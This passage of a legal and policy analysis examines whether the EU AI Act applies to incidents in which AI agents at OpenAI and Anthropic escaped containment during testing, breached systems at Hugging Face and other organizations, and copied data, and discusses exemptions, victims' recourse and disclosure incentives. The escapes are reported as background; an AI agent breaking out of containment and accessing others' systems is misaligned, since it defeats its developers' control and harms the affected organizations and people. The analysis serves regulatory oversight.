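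Virkkunen met the scientific panel on 9 October. According to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026), she said that day that the existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents. The panel's experts, however, warned of inadequate security at leading developers and feared that many incidents were going unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report.

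Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's incidents. The AI Office found these documents insufficient and in October sent formal requests about every breach of containment. The panel contributed questions to these requests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) made the investigation public on 14 October.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two days later, Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that the investigations could open in December but might slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were still assessing the companies' replies. Nobody has yet established that either company broke the Act.

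### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

The companies' best defense is that the incidents happened during research. Three provisions support it:

- Article 2(6) excludes models that someone develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development.
- Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model is on the market or in service. The work must still comply with other EU law, and testing in real-world conditions is not exempt.
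- Article 3(63) leaves models used for research, development or prototyping before their release out of the definition of a general-purpose AI model.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape as the company putting it into service. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, similarly argues from the Act's definitions that a company becomes a model's provider only when it first makes the model available in the EU, so the duties in Article 55 begin only at release.

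The Commission reads the exemption more narrowly. An unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

The comparison is a stronger argument that the Act should apply than that it does. Under the Act, a company puts a model on the market by supplying it commercially, and OpenAI supplied nothing to Hugging Face. The exception for real-world testing does not obviously help the argument either. The Act uses that term for deliberately trying out an AI system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and these agents were supposed to stay inside. Scannell's reading fits the Act's wording better for a model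 that its developer never intended to release.

The Commission has other arguments that depend less on the escape itself. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 of the EU AI Act offers some support for this, because it requires developers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. Including that word would have little effect if development were always exempt. Under the preamble, developers should also evaluate models before releasing them, which makes sense only if a release makes them answerable for some of what they did beforehand.

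But this argument works only if a model has reached the market. The AI Office could use it if OpenAI later sold the research model or a closely related one, or if a model already on the market took part in the attack. The argument may be easier to apply to Anthropic. Faisal lists Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 separately from the unreleased model, and if either was on sale in the EU when it escaped, the exemption for unreleased models would not cover it. Anthropic could reply that testing a released model is still research, but Article 2(8) exempts only activity before release.

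Article 2(6) is the least promising defense for either company. A business that uses a research model to improve its products would struggle to show that science was the model's sole purpose.

If the narrow reading prevails, a developer could keep its most capable model in-house indefinitely without having any duties to the AI Office for it, which is the gap Papadatos identified in the Code. Legislators could close this gap by making the duties begin when training reaches a certain scale. According to Huxiu's commentary, American states have moved slightly in this direction. California counts the compute used for retraining, and Illinois includes development among the activities that bring a company under its law. The main disclosure duties in both states still begin with deployment.

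### What Hugging Face can claim

The AI Act gives the victims of these incidents very little recourse. The right to an explanation doesn't apply, and Hugging Face could complain to the AI Office under Article 89 only if it had built something on an OpenAI model. Any fine would go into public funds.

Article 55 requires a developer to report a serious incident to the authorities, but does not require it to tell the victims. OpenAI said on 1 October that it had notified more than 100 organizations whose systems its agents may have accessed. Some of these organizations may not have known for weeks that they had something to investigate.

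To get compensation, they would have to rely on contract law or national negligence rules. According to Huxiu's commentary, Hugging Face did not publicly pursue OpenAI and instead worked with it to repair the damage. Bot Mutiny reports that a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer crime law, and that OpenAI calls the case completely without merit. Prosecuting the company in Europe for hacking would be difficult, because such offenses generally require intent and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to break in.

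A person whose data the agents copied would again have to rely on the GDPR, which lets people claim compensation for harm caused by a violation. The organization holding the data must normally notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of a breach, and must tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. But it can do this only once it knows about the breach, and in these cases it might find out only if the developer tells it.

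### Relying on what developers disclose

Most of what the AI Office knows about what happened over the summer came from the two companies. OpenAI had evidence of escapes in May, when nobody outside the company could have acted on it. Anthropic found its three incidents by searching its records after OpenAI's disclosure. Without that disclosure, Anthropic might not have looked, and the three organizations and the AI Office might never have heard of the incidents.

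If the Commission fines OpenAI partly because of a report the company may not have been required to make, the next developer's lawyers will advise it to read the research exemption literally and stay silent. But if the Commission does not penalize the incidents, developers will learn that they can ignore warnings with little penalty. The Commission could reduce this problem by penalizing the failure to act on the May warnings and lowering the fine in return for prompt disclosure. Article 101 leaves room for this because it requires the Commission to consider the gravity and duration of a breach.

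Formal requests also give developers a stronger incentive to disclose fully, because an incomplete answer to the AI Office risks a fine of up to 3% of turnover, while an incomplete blog post risks embarrassment. By asking for *every* breach of containment, the AI Office made it riskier to omit an incident like RubyGems. It should regularly ask every developer of a model with systemic risk the same question, not only the two that have already admitted to an incident.

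A resident evaluator could fill part of the remaining gap by noticing what the company has missed or chosen to ignore. Someone from METR or Apollo with access to OpenAI's test records in late May might have recognized the escapes as a warning and argued for stopping the evaluation, but could not have ordered the company to stop. The evaluator's contract would have determined whether the AI Office heard about the disagreement before July, and Article 55 does not require such a contract to include a right to alert the authorities.
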